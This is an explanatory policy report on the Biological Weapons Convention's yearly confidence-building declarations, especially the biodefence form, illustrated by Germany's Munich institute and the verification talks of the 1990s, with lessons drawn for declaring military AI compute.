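# Biodefence declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, and what they suggest for declaring national-security AI compute

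## The Biological Weapons Convention and its annual declarations

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a 1972 treaty in which states promise never to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. It has 189 members, known as states parties. Since 1987, each has been expected to send the United Nations yearly forms on matters such as its high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and, since 1991, its research on defence against biological attack (biodefence). Some of that research takes place in military laboratories. No inspector compares the forms with what happens there, and no international office is responsible for analysing them. The BWC therefore offers almost four decades of experience of what happens when governments ask one another to declare sensitive military research and nobody checks the answers. The same question now arises for military artificial intelligence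 (AI).

### A ban that turns on purpose

The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) web page *Biological Weapons Convention*, no earlier disarmament treaty between many states had outlawed a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons.

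Article I bans states parties from making, keeping or obtaining microbes or toxins whose kind and amount have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" (prophylactic means disease-preventing). It also bans them from having weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use such microbes or toxins for hostile purposes. The article does not list forbidden microbes or set a limit in grams, so whether a flask of anthrax bacteria is lawful depends on whether the laboratory holding it is testing vaccines or preparing an attack.

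From outside, a defensive biological laboratory can look much like an offensive one. Researchers testing a vaccine, mask or detector may have to grow the agent, turn it into an aerosol and expose animals to it, and a weapons designer would want many of the same results. In *U.S. Approach to the Working Group* (2024), a paper for a BWC meeting, the United States argued that routine inspections would not yield the information needed to verify compliance. It reasoned that whether an activity breaks the ban depends largely on intent, and that tens of thousands of facilities worldwide have equipment or materials that could serve either purpose. Inspectors could visit only a few of them each year, and a state could defeat the system by leaving an offensive site off its list.

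Russia and Iran, among others, still want a legally binding verification mechanism. The American argument seems stronger for small research laboratories than for military-scale production, because Article I also covers quantities and delivery equipment, which an inspector could see.

The 1972 treaty provides for no inspectors. Part of the reason may be how biological weapons came to have their own treaty. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling...* gives this history alongside the treaty text. Postwar disarmament talks had usually treated chemical and biological weapons together. In July 1969 Britain proposed banning only biological weapons, and the United States supported the proposal. The Americans pointed out that armies had used chemical weapons in modern war and that many states kept them as a deterrent. Those states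 would hesitate to give them up without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. Biological weapons, the Americans argued, presented "less intractable problems". That November President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and confined the American programme to defensive research.

The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but dropped that demand in March 1971. By August, the United States and the Soviet Union had submitted identical drafts. Governments probably accepted a ban without checks because they thought they were giving up little of military value, though this is an inference that the State Department does not draw. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 110 votes to 0. France abstained, partly because its representative found the international controls inadequate.

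The treaty does not provide for inspections. Article V instead commits states parties to consult one another about any problem, and Article VI allows a state that finds another in breach to take its evidence to the UN Security Council. The Council may open an investigation, though each of its five permanent members has a veto. Neither article requires governments to report routinely on their permitted work, so a state with doubts about another's military laboratory could ask questions, rely on its own intelligence, or make an accusation.

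### From four measures to six forms

The BWC's yearly information exchange, known as the confidence-building measures (CBMs), dates from the Second Review Conference in September 1986. Review conferences, normally held every five years, are meetings at which states parties examine how the treaty is working. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), describe the exchange as compensating for the convention's lack of a verification system. The conference set a more modest aim, to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology.

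It agreed on four measures, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022). States were to exchange data on high-containment laboratories, report disease outbreaks that departed from the normal pattern, encourage the publication of relevant research, and promote contacts between scientists. None dealt specifically with biodefence programmes, although the first could cover a defence laboratory.

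The conference left the details to experts from 39 states parties, who met in Geneva from 31 March to 15 April 1987. They produced standard forms for three of the measures, but not for the one on publications, and set 15 October 1987 as the deadline for the first exchange. Later returns were due by 15 April each year and had to cover the previous calendar year, a rule that still stands. It was less clear who would pay for the work, because the UN Secretariat said it would cost the UN's regular budget nothing and the states parties did not explicitly agree to pay for it.

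The Third Review Conference, in September 1991, gave the system roughly its present shape. It extended the first measure to national biodefence programmes and added measures on legislation, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine factories. It also introduced a cover sheet where a state with little to report could tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". The Seventh Review Conference made the last revision in 2011, simplifying some forms and deleting Form D, which covered contacts between scientists. The other forms kept their letters, so the list in UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures* skips D.

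| Form | What the state reports | Measure agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover sheet: "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" | 1991 |
| A, Part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment | 1986 |
| A, Part 2 | Biodefence programmes and their facilities, including military ones | 1991 |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease and similar events caused by toxins | 1986 |
| C | Publication of research and use of the knowledge gained | 1986 |
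| E | Laws, regulations and other national measures | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | 1991 |
| G | Facilities that produce vaccines for people | 1991 |

Completed forms can be quite specific. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) includes a sample adapted from an Australian return. Its entry for the animal health laboratory at Geelong lists the address, funding sources, diseases under study and floor area of each maximum-containment unit, including a 90-square-metre laboratory. A sample from New Zealand is mostly a short note on one laboratory and a statement that the country has no biodefence programme. The CBM system gives readers no way to check either country's account.

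The declaration forms have changed very little since 1991, although biology has changed a great deal. A working group of states parties has been discussing updates to the forms, among other reforms, since 2023. Richard Guthrie of the monitoring project CBW Events reported in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that delegates had provisionally agreed their text on CBMs in August 2026. The agreement holds only if they adopt the group's whole report, and their final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

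### The path of a return

A return is one state's set of completed forms for one year. A national contact point, which is an official or office named by the government, prepares the return but rarely has all the data. UNODA's guide suggests a meeting of the ministries concerned in January, reminders in early February and a full draft by mid-March. The information for the biodefence form will almost always have to come from the ministry of defence, which may have to ask each laboratory for it.

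The U.S. Department of State has published a chart of how it compiled the annual U.S. return in about 2011. In early December the department wrote to other agencies and to academic and private institutions to request their data. The contributors included the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Laboratory heads and other specialists entered the information, and an administrator in each body approved it. The State Department assembled the report in early March, the agencies reviewed the whole draft later that month, and the department sent the return to Geneva in early April. Several people therefore read a U.S. return before it is filed, but the final reviewers all work for the government that files it. They can catch mistakes but would probably miss an omission that one agency deliberately made and hid from the others.

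Daniel Feakes, chief of the BWC's Implementation Support Unit (ISU), told delegates in August 2025 that in many countries the contact point has no legal authority to demand information from other parts of government. His briefing is transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). In a poll at a 2024 workshop for contact points, 42% of respondents had worked on the forms for only one or two years. An incomplete return can therefore result from a contact point's lack of authority or experience, as well as from deliberate secrecy.

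States parties send their returns to the ISU, a small office within UNODA in Geneva that they created in 2006. Before then, UNODA bound the returns together unaltered, in a mixture of six languages, and sent the volume, typically more than 1,000 pages, to the states' diplomatic missions. It had no explicit authority even to send reminders. The ISU sends reminders three months before the deadline, trains officials, answers questions and counts the returns. It accepts late returns because, as UNODA's *How to submit* puts it, a late submission is "much better than failing to make a submission at all".

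Its mandate does not include analysing what the returns contain. At the August 2025 meeting, Switzerland said a report on content as well as numbers would be valuable. Iran wanted any such compilation to exclude open sources, meaning published material from outside the returns. That would rule out the simplest way to notice when a return conflicts with the public record.

The ISU places each return on an online platform, which took its present form in March 2024 and holds more than 2,300 returns going back to 1987. The filing state decides whether anyone can read its return or only other states parties, which need a password. Any visitor to the platform's front page, UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions*, can see which states have filed and click on a country's name to open its public returns. By mid-August 2025, 65% of that year's filers had restricted their returns and 35% had made them public.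 Shearer and colleagues note that Belgium and the United States each filed both a public and a restricted version in 2023, so a public return may not include everything a government has told other states parties.

Governments are also the only readers with access to the full collection, and few of them seem to use it much. In the same workshop poll, 29% of respondents said they never looked at other states' returns, 30% said they hardly did, and 7% said they did regularly. About 60 people answered, and Feakes cautioned that they were not necessarily representative. But contact points are the officials who know the forms best, so interest is probably not much greater elsewhere in their governments.

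### Declaration, confidence-building and verification

In the broad sense, a declaration is a government's formal statement about its own activities or holdings. Arms-control diplomats often use the word only for statements that a treaty requires and that others may then check. Feakes evidently meant the narrower sense when telling delegates that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification". A CBM return is still a declaration in the broad sense, and the titles of Forms E, F and G all begin with that word.

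Confidence-building means giving other governments information so that they have less cause for suspicion, but it does not lead to a finding on whether a state has kept its promises. Verification is meant to support such a finding through an agreed procedure by which others test whether the state's declarations are true and complete. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes such a procedure. In 2023, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, international inspectors made six routine visits to British sites to verify the country's declarations. One was to the defence laboratory at Porton Down, so military research can be subject to inspection.

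In CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), Guthrie notes that some analysts see confidence-building and verification as separate activities, while many others see them as points on a continuum. There is broad agreement, however, that BWC returns lack the detail needed to assess compliance. Cross-checking falls between confidence-building and verification. A government or an outside researcher compares a declaration with satellite images, publications or intelligence, but has no agreed procedure to follow and no right to enter the site.

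### The terms for AI

AI compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. A cluster is a set of these chips linked so they can work on one task. National-security compute is the share of AI compute that a state's military or intelligence agencies own or have reserved for themselves.

Governments might ask one another to declare national-security AI compute because it is one of the few ingredients of AI that are physical and countable. The number and type of chips in a cluster give a rough idea of how large a model its owner could train, or how many copies of one it could run. An international agreement to limit or monitor advanced AI would be incomplete if it covered companies but not armies and intelligence services. They are also the owners least likely to admit foreign inspectors, so an unchecked declaration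 is the easiest thing to ask of them. As with a biodefence laboratory, the equipment alone would reveal little about its purpose, since the same cluster could be used to plan hospital supplies or design a cyberattack.

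## What the forms ask about military biodefence

States parties use Form A, Part 2 to report the funding, staff, floor space and research topics of their biodefence programmes. On the blank form, which UNODA reprints in its guide, a state first declares whether it has a biodefence programme, then describes each programme as a whole, and finally completes a separate sheet for every laboratory that meets a threshold.

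### From programme to laboratory

Part 2 (i) is a yes-or-no question. A state must answer yes if it has any national programme of biodefence research and development on its territory or "under its jurisdiction or control anywhere". The form's examples of such work are disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment, research on how microbes cause illness and how severe it is, aerobiology (the behaviour of microbes in air), detection, work on toxins, physical protection, decontamination and "other related research". The 1991 rules call a "no" answer a null report.

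A state that answers yes completes Part 2 (ii), which has seven items. The state describes the aims of each programme, the main lines of research, the total funding and where the money comes from. It must also say whether companies, universities or other bodies outside the defence establishment do any of the work under contract and, if so, what share of the money they receive and what they study. It provides a diagram of who reports to whom, which should include each participating facility. The last item specifies which facilities need a separate sheet.

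That sheet, Part 2 (iii), is the most detailed part of the whole CBM system. For each facility the state gives:

- the name, postal address and geographical location;
- the floor area of its laboratories at biosafety levels 2, 3 and 4, and in total;
- the number of staff, divided into military and civilian, and again into scientists, engineers, technicians and support staff;
- the scientific disciplines represented and the approximate number of contractors on site;
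- the sources of funding, including whether the ministry of defence pays for all or part of the work, and the amounts for research, for development, and for testing and evaluation;
- the publication policy, with a list of the past year's publicly available papers and reports;
- a brief description of the biodefence work, including the types of microbes and toxins studied and any outdoor studies of biological aerosols.

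Biosafety levels are a scale of precautions. Level 4, the highest, is for microbes that usually cause serious disease, spread readily between individuals, and usually have no effective treatment or vaccine. The question about outdoor aerosols is the only one on the sheet that concerns a particular kind of experiment.

The most striking gap is that the sheet requires states to report the types of microbes they hold but not the amounts, although Article I covers both. A laboratory with a few test tubes of anthrax bacteria and one with several hundred litres could give the same answer. States also do not have to list individual projects, production equipment such as fermenters, or plans for the coming year. Even an honest and complete return would therefore leave out some of what a reader needs to apply the treaty's test.

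### The threshold for a facility sheet

A facility needs its own sheet if it has "a substantial proportion of its resources devoted to" a national biodefence programme. The rule covers governmental and non-governmental facilities, whether in the state's territory or under its jurisdiction or control elsewhere. Neither the form nor UNODA's guidance on it gives a figure for "substantial", so one government could set the threshold at 10% and another at 50%.

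The rule also measures how much a laboratory depends on biodefence, which is different from how much biodefence depends on the laboratory. Suppose that a company has ten employees, all working on a defence ministry contract, while a national health institute has 2,000 employees, of whom 40 work on biodefence. The company clearly qualifies. The institute does four times as much biodefence work but devotes only 2% of its staff to it, and its government could reasonably leave it out. (A form for AI compute would face the same choice between a cluster's absolute size and the share of it that the military uses.)

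The 1991 rules printed above the form set a slightly different test, calling for information on the "defence and other governmental facilities" in which the programme "is concentrated". Under that wording, the health institute would count if it did most of the country's biodefence work, but the company would not, because it is not a government facility. The form's wording presumably takes precedence, because it is more specific and is what officials fill in. Still, a government that wanted to leave out a laboratory would have some room to choose which wording to follow.

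Outsiders can rarely tell whether a government has applied the threshold properly. Where a facility does both biodefence and other work, the state reports only the biodefence portion. This keeps hospital diagnostics and cattle vaccines out of a military form, but readers can't see the total they would need to calculate the proportion. The vagueness also complicates accusations of omission. In a report covered by The Washington Times (2025), the U.S. government said that China's returns had omitted two military laboratories. To prove that this broke the form's rules, the U.S. would have to show that each laboratory existed and how much of its resources went on biodefence.

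The word "programme" also needs a definition, but Part 2 only lists activities. Many of these, such as research on prevention, diagnosis and treatment, are ordinary medicine that any large teaching hospital does. UNODA's guidance on Form F, the form on past programmes, defines a defensive programme as all the activities and studies that a state party finances with the aim of developing protection against biological weapons, however simple or advanced the science. This guidance has no formal status. Under its definition, whether work counts depends on who finances it and why. The source of the money is usually on record, but it is up to the government to state the purpose.

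### The neighbouring forms

Form A, Part 1 covers laboratories with the highest level of containment, whatever they do and whoever owns them. Its threshold is much firmer, because it refers to the World Health Organization's laboratory manual and similar international standards. According to a footnote in UNODA's blank forms, if a level 4 laboratory takes part in a biodefence programme, the state enters only the laboratory's name in Part 1 and refers the reader to the sheet in Part 2. A state with no level 4 laboratory indicates the highest level it has and may add a short description. It need not name its level 3 laboratories, so a military laboratory at level 3 may appear nowhere in a return unless the government decides that it belongs in Part 2.

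States use Form F to declare any offensive or defensive programme they have run since 1 January 1946, with its dates and a summary of the work. They decide how much detail to give. For a defensive programme that is still running, the Form F entry ends on the date of the state's first declaration under Part 2, and the yearly returns cover later work. According to UNODA's guide, a state that then skips some years should file a new Form F to cover the gap.

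The guide's lists of offensive and defensive activities overlap. Both include aerobiology, work on toxins, and studies of pathogenicity and virulence. The offensive list adds items such as production methods, means of delivery, and ways to evade detection or defeat treatment. A reader who finds "aerobiology" in a biodefence declaration therefore learns the subject of the research but not whether it is offensive or defensive.

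The cover sheet has two tick boxes for each form. "Nothing to declare" means that the state has nothing that fits the form, for example because it has no biodefence programme. "Nothing new to declare" means that its earlier answer still stands, and the state adds the year of that answer. UNODA asks officials to write the same words on the form itself, since a blank form could mean either of these things or that somebody forgot to fill it in.

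The second box is only as accurate as the earlier return it refers to. Britain described its past offensive programme in 1992 and did not update that account until 2012. It then reported that a review of files at the National Archives had found experiments from the early 1940s on using animal diseases, including foot and mouth disease and swine fever, against livestock. Britain volunteered this correction, since Form F requires nothing from before 1946. But for the previous two decades, its officials could have ticked the box in good faith even though the account was incomplete. The box should rarely apply to a working laboratory's facility sheet, because the list of the past year's papers will have changed.

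### A laboratory in Munich

Germany has declared its biodefence programme regularly since 1992 and has published its returns since 2007. Its 2016 return is useful to examine because in August of that year outsiders visited the main military laboratory it lists. *Increasing Transparency in Biodefence* (Lentzos 2016) describes both the return and the visit, which Lentzos, a researcher at King's College London, joined as an independent observer.

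Germany declared five facilities in 2016. The first on its list was the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, the German armed forces' main centre for medical biodefence research. Readers can compare the institute's 2016 sheet with an earlier one in UNODA's guide.

| Item on the facility sheet | Figures for 2011 | 2016 return |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 laboratories | 1,258 m² | 1,258 m² |
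| Level 3 laboratories | 67 m² | 67 m² |
| Level 4 laboratories | None | None |
| Total staff | 65 | 65 |
| Military / civilian | 41 / 24 | 41 / 24 |
| Scientists / technicians / administrative and support staff | 21 / 38 / 6 | 20 / 39 / 6 |
| Outdoor aerosol studies | None | None |

The 2016 sheet describes a small institute with 95% of its laboratory space at level 2. Its researchers develop ways to detect and identify dangerous microbes quickly, build collections of genetic sequences that help to trace where a microbe came from, and study how the immune system responds to infection. The microbes include the groups of bacteria that cause anthrax, plague and brucellosis. The return lists 36 publications from the previous 12 months, a respectable number for 20 scientists, and a specialist could check them against the declared work. It also describes a conference on medical biodefence that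 the institute holds every two years, although the form does not require this.

The Munich institute's small size, 65 people in 1,325 square metres, is not enough to rule out a weapons programme. According to Britain's Form F, the wartime Biology Department at Porton Down had at most about 45 people, yet in 1942 and 1943 it produced five million cattle cakes containing anthrax spores, meant for dropping on enemy livestock. Nothing suggests that the Munich institute does anything of the kind.

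Spending is harder to trace. Lentzos reports that Germany put its defence ministry's spending at about €9.1 million, but this covered medical defence against chemical, radiological and nuclear threats as well as biological ones, so the biological share cannot be worked out from the total. The earlier return in UNODA's guide shows that about 13% of the ministry's biodefence money, or roughly €1.2 million, went to contractors and other outside bodies in 2011. Germany explained in one sentence that they supplied expertise and hardware, and that their research areas were the same as the ministry's. Unpublished work is even harder to trace, because states are asked to list only publicly available papers. Germany mentions in both returns that the institute's results also go into reports to the defence ministry, but readers cannot tell how many of these reports there are or what they cover.

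The two columns match almost exactly. This may be because the institute had the same building and a fixed number of posts. But UNODA advises officials to start each return from the previous year's and amend whatever has changed, so an old figure can easily be left in by mistake. The staff categories did change slightly, so somebody had probably looked at that part of the form, but nothing else on the sheet indicates which explanation is right.

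Outsiders could ask for much more during the visit than the sheet provides. Germany invited 20 representatives of other states parties to the institute for two days, and according to Lentzos a German official said they would see "first hand the authenticity" of the country's returns. They could question staff, look briefly at laboratory journals, request photographs and ask to see documents up to the lowest grade of secrecy. Two could enter the level 3 laboratory. The hosts reserved the right to refuse access, for instance to protect national security or unpublished results, but promised to explain any refusal and offer an alternative. The visitors concluded that the institute's activities served purposes the treaty allows. Their finding deserves more weight than the sheet alone, though it covered only one of five facilities, and Germany had chosen which one.

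### Hard cases

Work below the highest level of containment is the easiest case, because Part 2 has no minimum containment level. A system that relied on Part 1 alone would miss much of the research that matters most. For example, the Munich institute has no level 4 laboratory, but its staff published a study of Bulgarian strains of the anthrax bacterium in 2011, and anthrax was the agent in Britain's wartime stockpile.

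A civilian institute with one small defence contract will usually not need a facility sheet, since the contract is unlikely to take up a substantial proportion of its resources. The return should still include the contract's cost in the programme's total and its subject in the summary of contracted work. The institute should also appear in the organisational diagram, which has no threshold. But the reader would not learn how many people worked on the contract, in what kind of laboratory or with which microbes. Those details could matter a great deal if the contract were for a single sensitive experiment.

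Part 2 contains no exemption for secret work, so if a state runs a classified project in a laboratory it has already declared, the project's staff, floor area and budget should be in the totals. The form calls for only the "principal" activities at programme level and a brief account of the work at each facility, and a government could cover almost any project with a phrase such as "research on detection". The CBMs also permit some secrecy. Under Form C, states agreed in 1991 that basic research should generally be unclassified, but that applied research need be unclassified only as far as national and commercial interests allow. The forms have no box for stating that something has been withheld, so the entries for a laboratory with a secret project and a laboratory without one can be identical. Restricting the return to other states parties would not solve the problem, because a secret shared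 with 188 governments would probably leak.

Threat assessment is probably the most troublesome category. This is research on what an attacker could do, so that defenders know what to prepare for, and it may involve making a microbe more dangerous or testing how well it spreads. It counts as biodefence if its aim is protection. The list does not name it, but a state could report it under pathogenicity, aerobiology or "other related research". The form's only separate question about it is the one on outdoor aerosols.

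Britain's historical declaration, which UNODA reproduces, shows how hard it can be to distinguish defensive from offensive research. The scientists who began the British programme in 1940 assumed that they could develop an effective defence only by fully examining the methods of attack. Between 1948 and 1955 Britain tested live pathogens at sea, off the Bahamas and the Scottish coast, partly to learn how clouds of microbes behave in realistic conditions. It declared these trials as defensive research. It acknowledged that they had begun while it was still pursuing offensive work, but argued that the data were relevant to defence. They surely were, but they would have been relevant to attack too. If a government that had both kinds of programme could declare the trials as defensive decades later, a foreign reader has little chance of classifying such work correctly from a few lines in a current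 return.

The last case is a laboratory in one country that another country's government helps to fund. If the funder controls it, as it would a military laboratory on an overseas base, the words "under its jurisdiction or control anywhere" plainly apply. But many such laboratories belong to the host government. The funder can then say that it has no control, and the host can say that the laboratory works on public health and is not part of any biodefence programme. Both answers may be honest, and the laboratory will appear on neither country's Form A, Part 2. The guide defines a programme by who finances the work, which would suggest that the funder should declare the laboratory, but the question on the form is about territory and control.

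The Munich institute's foreign projects fall into this grey area. The Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology's *International Biosecurity* web page describes a network it helped set up in Kazakhstan between 2013 and 2022 to diagnose diseases caused by potential biological warfare agents. The institute's leaflet *Ukraine* lists further projects in Ukraine, Georgia, Uzbekistan, Tunisia and West Africa under a German foreign ministry programme. The stated purpose is to reduce the risks from dangerous microbes, including their use by terrorists. The form lists diagnostic methods among biodefence activities, so one official might call this military institute's work biodefence research, while another might call it health aid. Training a technician to use an existing test is hardly research, but developing a new test with local samples might be.

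### Proposals to close the gaps

One modest proposal is to state explicitly on the form that both military and civilian programmes count. The form already asks about "national" programmes and does not limit them to the armed forces, but an official could easily read "biological defence" as only the ministry of defence's work. UNODA's guide reminds contact points to check with the ministries responsible for civil defence, counter-terrorism and homeland security as well.

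Germany already declares biodefence work outside its defence ministry. Its figures for 2011 cover the defence, interior and health ministries, and the health ministry's centre for biological security, with about €5.9 million, has its own facility sheet. Germany even included the €5,179 that the interior ministry spent on two workshops for laboratories. New wording would change nothing for governments this thorough. It would help where a contact point has been asking only the defence ministry, and it would remove an excuse for leaving out a civilian agency. It would not settle what share of a laboratory's resources is substantial.

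Russia has proposed a more contentious change, aimed at work abroad. Its *Proposals to Improve Biological Security and Enhance Confidence-Building Measures* (2022), a paper for the Ninth Review Conference that December, calls for a new form entitled "Biological defence research and development conducted outside the national territory". Russia argued that such research was not transparent enough, and pointed to laboratories that study potential warfare agents outside the territory of the state paying for them, some with money from foreign military agencies. It also alleged that disease outbreaks had worsened around such laboratories and that dangerous strains collected there had been moved to other countries. The paper offers no evidence for these allegations, and gives the new form a title but no questions or threshold.

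The argument for the form does not depend on the allegations. A laboratory that one state funds and another owns can be left out of both states' returns, and neighbouring states have good reason to want to know who pays for it and what it studies. States with nothing to hide would lose little by listing their projects, and Germany already publicises many of its own.

The objection is that the proposal is politically motivated and would stigmatise legitimate cooperation. The proposal's timing gives some support to the claim of political motivation. Earlier in 2022 Russia had accused the United States and Ukraine of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and had asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. France, Britain and the United States voted against, and the ten non-permanent members abstained. According to SIPRI, a peace research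 institute in Stockholm, none of the other members except China found Russia's evidence convincing. The new form on foreign laboratories was proposed within weeks of that vote. It would have kept attention on the accusation and might have seemed to concede that there was something to investigate.

The concern about stigma also has a precedent. Global Affairs Canada (2022), the Canadian foreign ministry, told a BWC meeting about a $60 million project to build a laboratory for human and animal health in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan. In 2011, after five years of cooperation between Canada and Kyrgyzstan, protesters denounced it as a "Laboratory of Death". Canada called the campaign disinformation and believed that the protesters had outside backing. Canada is not a neutral source, and its statement was about the campaign rather than Russia's form. But the same protesters could easily have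 cited an official document that listed the laboratory under "biological defence" as support for their claims.

Russia's idea has a simpler weakness. The new form would still cover only biodefence research, which would leave most of the gap open, because a government that regards its foreign projects as health aid could truthfully report that it had none. A better form might have a neutral title and have each state list the laboratories abroad that receive money or staff from its defence agencies, whatever the purpose. If host governments also had to list these laboratories, readers could at least compare the two accounts.

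## What "politically binding" means, and attempts to go further

A politically binding commitment is a promise that governments make to one another outside treaty law. Diplomats usually describe the BWC's yearly returns this way. A state that files nothing has not broken the convention, but it has failed to do what the states parties agreed to do, and the others can fairly ask why.

| | Treaty duty | Political commitment | Free choice |
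|---|---|---|---|
| Example under the BWC | Never keeping biological weapons | Filing a yearly CBM return | Inviting foreign experts into a military laboratory |
| Where it comes from | The text that each state joined | A consensus decision of a review conference | The government's own decision |
| What others can do if a state does not act | Allege a breach and go to the UN Security Council | Send reminders, ask questions and complain | Suggest it again |

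### Between a duty and a choice

Under the 1986 decision, states parties "are to implement" the measures "on the basis of mutual co-operation", as Guthrie quotes it in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Treaty drafters normally write "shall" for a duty and "may" for an option. "Are to" is firmer than a request, but the phrase about mutual cooperation makes it less clear what a state owes to others that do not file. Later review conferences used softer verbs, and "urged" or "called upon" states parties to file. Feakes, the ISU's chief, reminded delegates of this in August 2025, according to the United Nations (2025) transcript of the meeting. The UN General Assembly uses similar words every year.

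A state that doesn't submit a declaration faces very few consequences. The ISU sends a reminder, and other governments may raise the matter at a meeting, usually in general terms. They cannot take it to the Security Council under Article VI, which covers only breaches of the convention itself. No rule provides for fines, suspension of voting rights or laboratory inspections. The consequences of a false declaration are much the same. Even if it hides a weapons programme that breaches the convention, the false statement is not itself a breach.

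Governments can still appeal to the commitment. At the same meeting, Belarus asked for more information about Biocity, a large biotechnology park in neighbouring Lithuania, and hoped that Lithuania would provide it under the CBMs agreed in 1986 and 1991. Lithuania had no treaty duty to answer. It may also have had little political duty to do so, because Belarus described the site's laboratories as at least level 3, and the forms require a state to name a civilian laboratory at that level only if the laboratory does biodefence work or makes vaccines.

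Some practical questions also have no firm answer. Germany asked whether a new state party's first return should cover the year it joined or the year before. Feakes replied that this depended partly on the states. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives a new member 30 days to make its first declaration.

The difference also affects how governments collect information at home. States that join the chemical convention must pass laws to implement it, and officials can use those laws to demand information from companies. CBM contact points often lack such powers. A government could fix this by passing a law that requires laboratories to report, even though the CBM return is only politically binding internationally.

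### Can a consensus decision oblige every member?

States parties have never agreed on whether they are obliged to file declarations. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts in 2023 and 2024, 38 of them from BWC delegations, and found that some delegations believed they were obliged to file and others did not.

One argument that states are obliged to submit CBM returns is that review conferences decide by consensus, so no state party present objected to the CBMs. Another is that the conference used words of commitment when it could have written "may" or "are invited to". States also accept that other consensus decisions oblige them. The 1972 treaty doesn't mention the ISU, which collects the returns, or say how states should share its costs, but review conferences agreed on both, and the UN bills every state party. On this argument, if a consensus decision can oblige a government to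 pay for the ISU, it can also oblige that government to submit a return.

Those who call the returns voluntary argue that a state is legally bound only by the treaty text it consented to, often after a vote in its parliament, and that anything the text leaves out is voluntary. The text contains no duty to report. Article XII allows a conference to review how the convention is working, but changing the convention requires a separate procedure under Article XI, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. In their view, this procedure would be pointless if a review conference could create new duties by announcing them.

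The appeal to consensus is weaker for states that joined late. Comoros and Kiribati became the 188th and 189th states parties in 2025, and there has been no review conference since 2022, so neither has had a chance to support or block a decision on CBMs. A state that joins a treaty arguably accepts its established practices, but that is a looser kind of consent than joining in a consensus decision.

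The comparison with the budget shows that states treat some obligations as real even though the treaty does not mention them. It is weaker evidence that those obligations are strong. States parties fall behind on their payments, and in August 2025 delegates could not agree whether a state in arrears should lose access to a planned scheme for international assistance. Paying also differs from sharing information about military laboratories, because a government can pay its share without revealing anything.

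Filing is not a legal duty, as those who call it voluntary argue, but a promise does not become optional just because no court would enforce it. Algeria's delegate expressed both ideas in August 2025, describing the CBMs as voluntary by nature and then saying that Algeria gave priority to filing complete returns on time "in strict adherence to our convention obligations".

States parties seem to have made a genuine commitment in 1986 and to have deliberately kept it from being legally binding. A lawyer might argue that the CBMs are binding because they spell out the duty to consult in Article V. A later agreement among the parties can, after all, count in interpreting a treaty. But Article V is about problems that have arisen, whereas a CBM return is due every April even if nobody has a complaint. The softer verbs of later conferences also weaken the argument.

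The dispute came up again in August 2025, when, as CBW Events reported, delegates largely restated their old positions. Several supported settling it by making returns mandatory. A review conference could replace "are to" with "shall", but the duty would still rest on a conference decision, so the same argument would start again. A legal duty would need an amendment or a protocol (a separate agreement attached to a treaty). Either would bind only the states that accepted it, and those would probably be the ones that already file.

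Making the declarations compulsory would also do little to help governments that lack the staff to complete them. Bhutan told the meeting that the main problem for many small states was technical capacity, not political will. Switzerland suggested that if states parties ever draw up declarations for a verification system, they could then consider making some of the existing forms legally binding. That would at least connect the legal duty to declare with a means of checking the declarations, as governments tried to do in the 1990s.

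### From 21 measures to a draft protocol

The Third Review Conference of 1991, which added the biodefence form, also asked government experts to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, reported in September 1993 on 21 measures, some for use on site and others from a distance. They included declarations, reviews of scientific publications, satellite imagery, staff interviews, sampling and continuous monitoring of a plant.

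The experts considered how much each measure would reveal, whether it could separate banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and whether it would endanger commercial secrets. They thought no measure would be enough by itself, and also looked at combinations. For example, inspectors can use a declaration to decide where to go, and the possibility of a visit gives the state a reason to make its declaration accurate. The experts concluded only that "some of the potential verification measures" would help to strengthen the convention, not that the BWC could be verified. How much assurance would be enough was a political question, outside their technical mandate.

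Guthrie points out that nobody has examined the technical side as thoroughly since. Governments debating verification therefore still rely on a study that predates cheap genetic sequencing. Newer methods might make some of the 21 measures more useful, while the spread of biological equipment has probably made others less useful.

A special conference in September 1994 set up an Ad Hoc Group, open to all states parties, to negotiate a legally binding protocol to the convention. The talks began in 1995 and ran for more than six years. In March 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a complete text with his own compromises where governments disagreed.

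Under these drafts, declaring a biodefence programme would have become a legal duty. A state would have given an account of its past programmes when it joined the protocol, and would then have declared its current biodefence work each year, together with facilities that met set criteria. It would also have declared other sites of concern, such as maximum-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain facilities working with listed microbes and toxins. Much of this resembled the CBM forms. What was new was the machinery behind them:

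- a permanent international organisation would have received the declarations and examined them;
- its staff would have visited declared facilities, some of them chosen at random;
- if a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, other states could have started a formal procedure to clarify it;
- a state that suspected a breach could have asked for an investigation, including at a site that nobody had declared.

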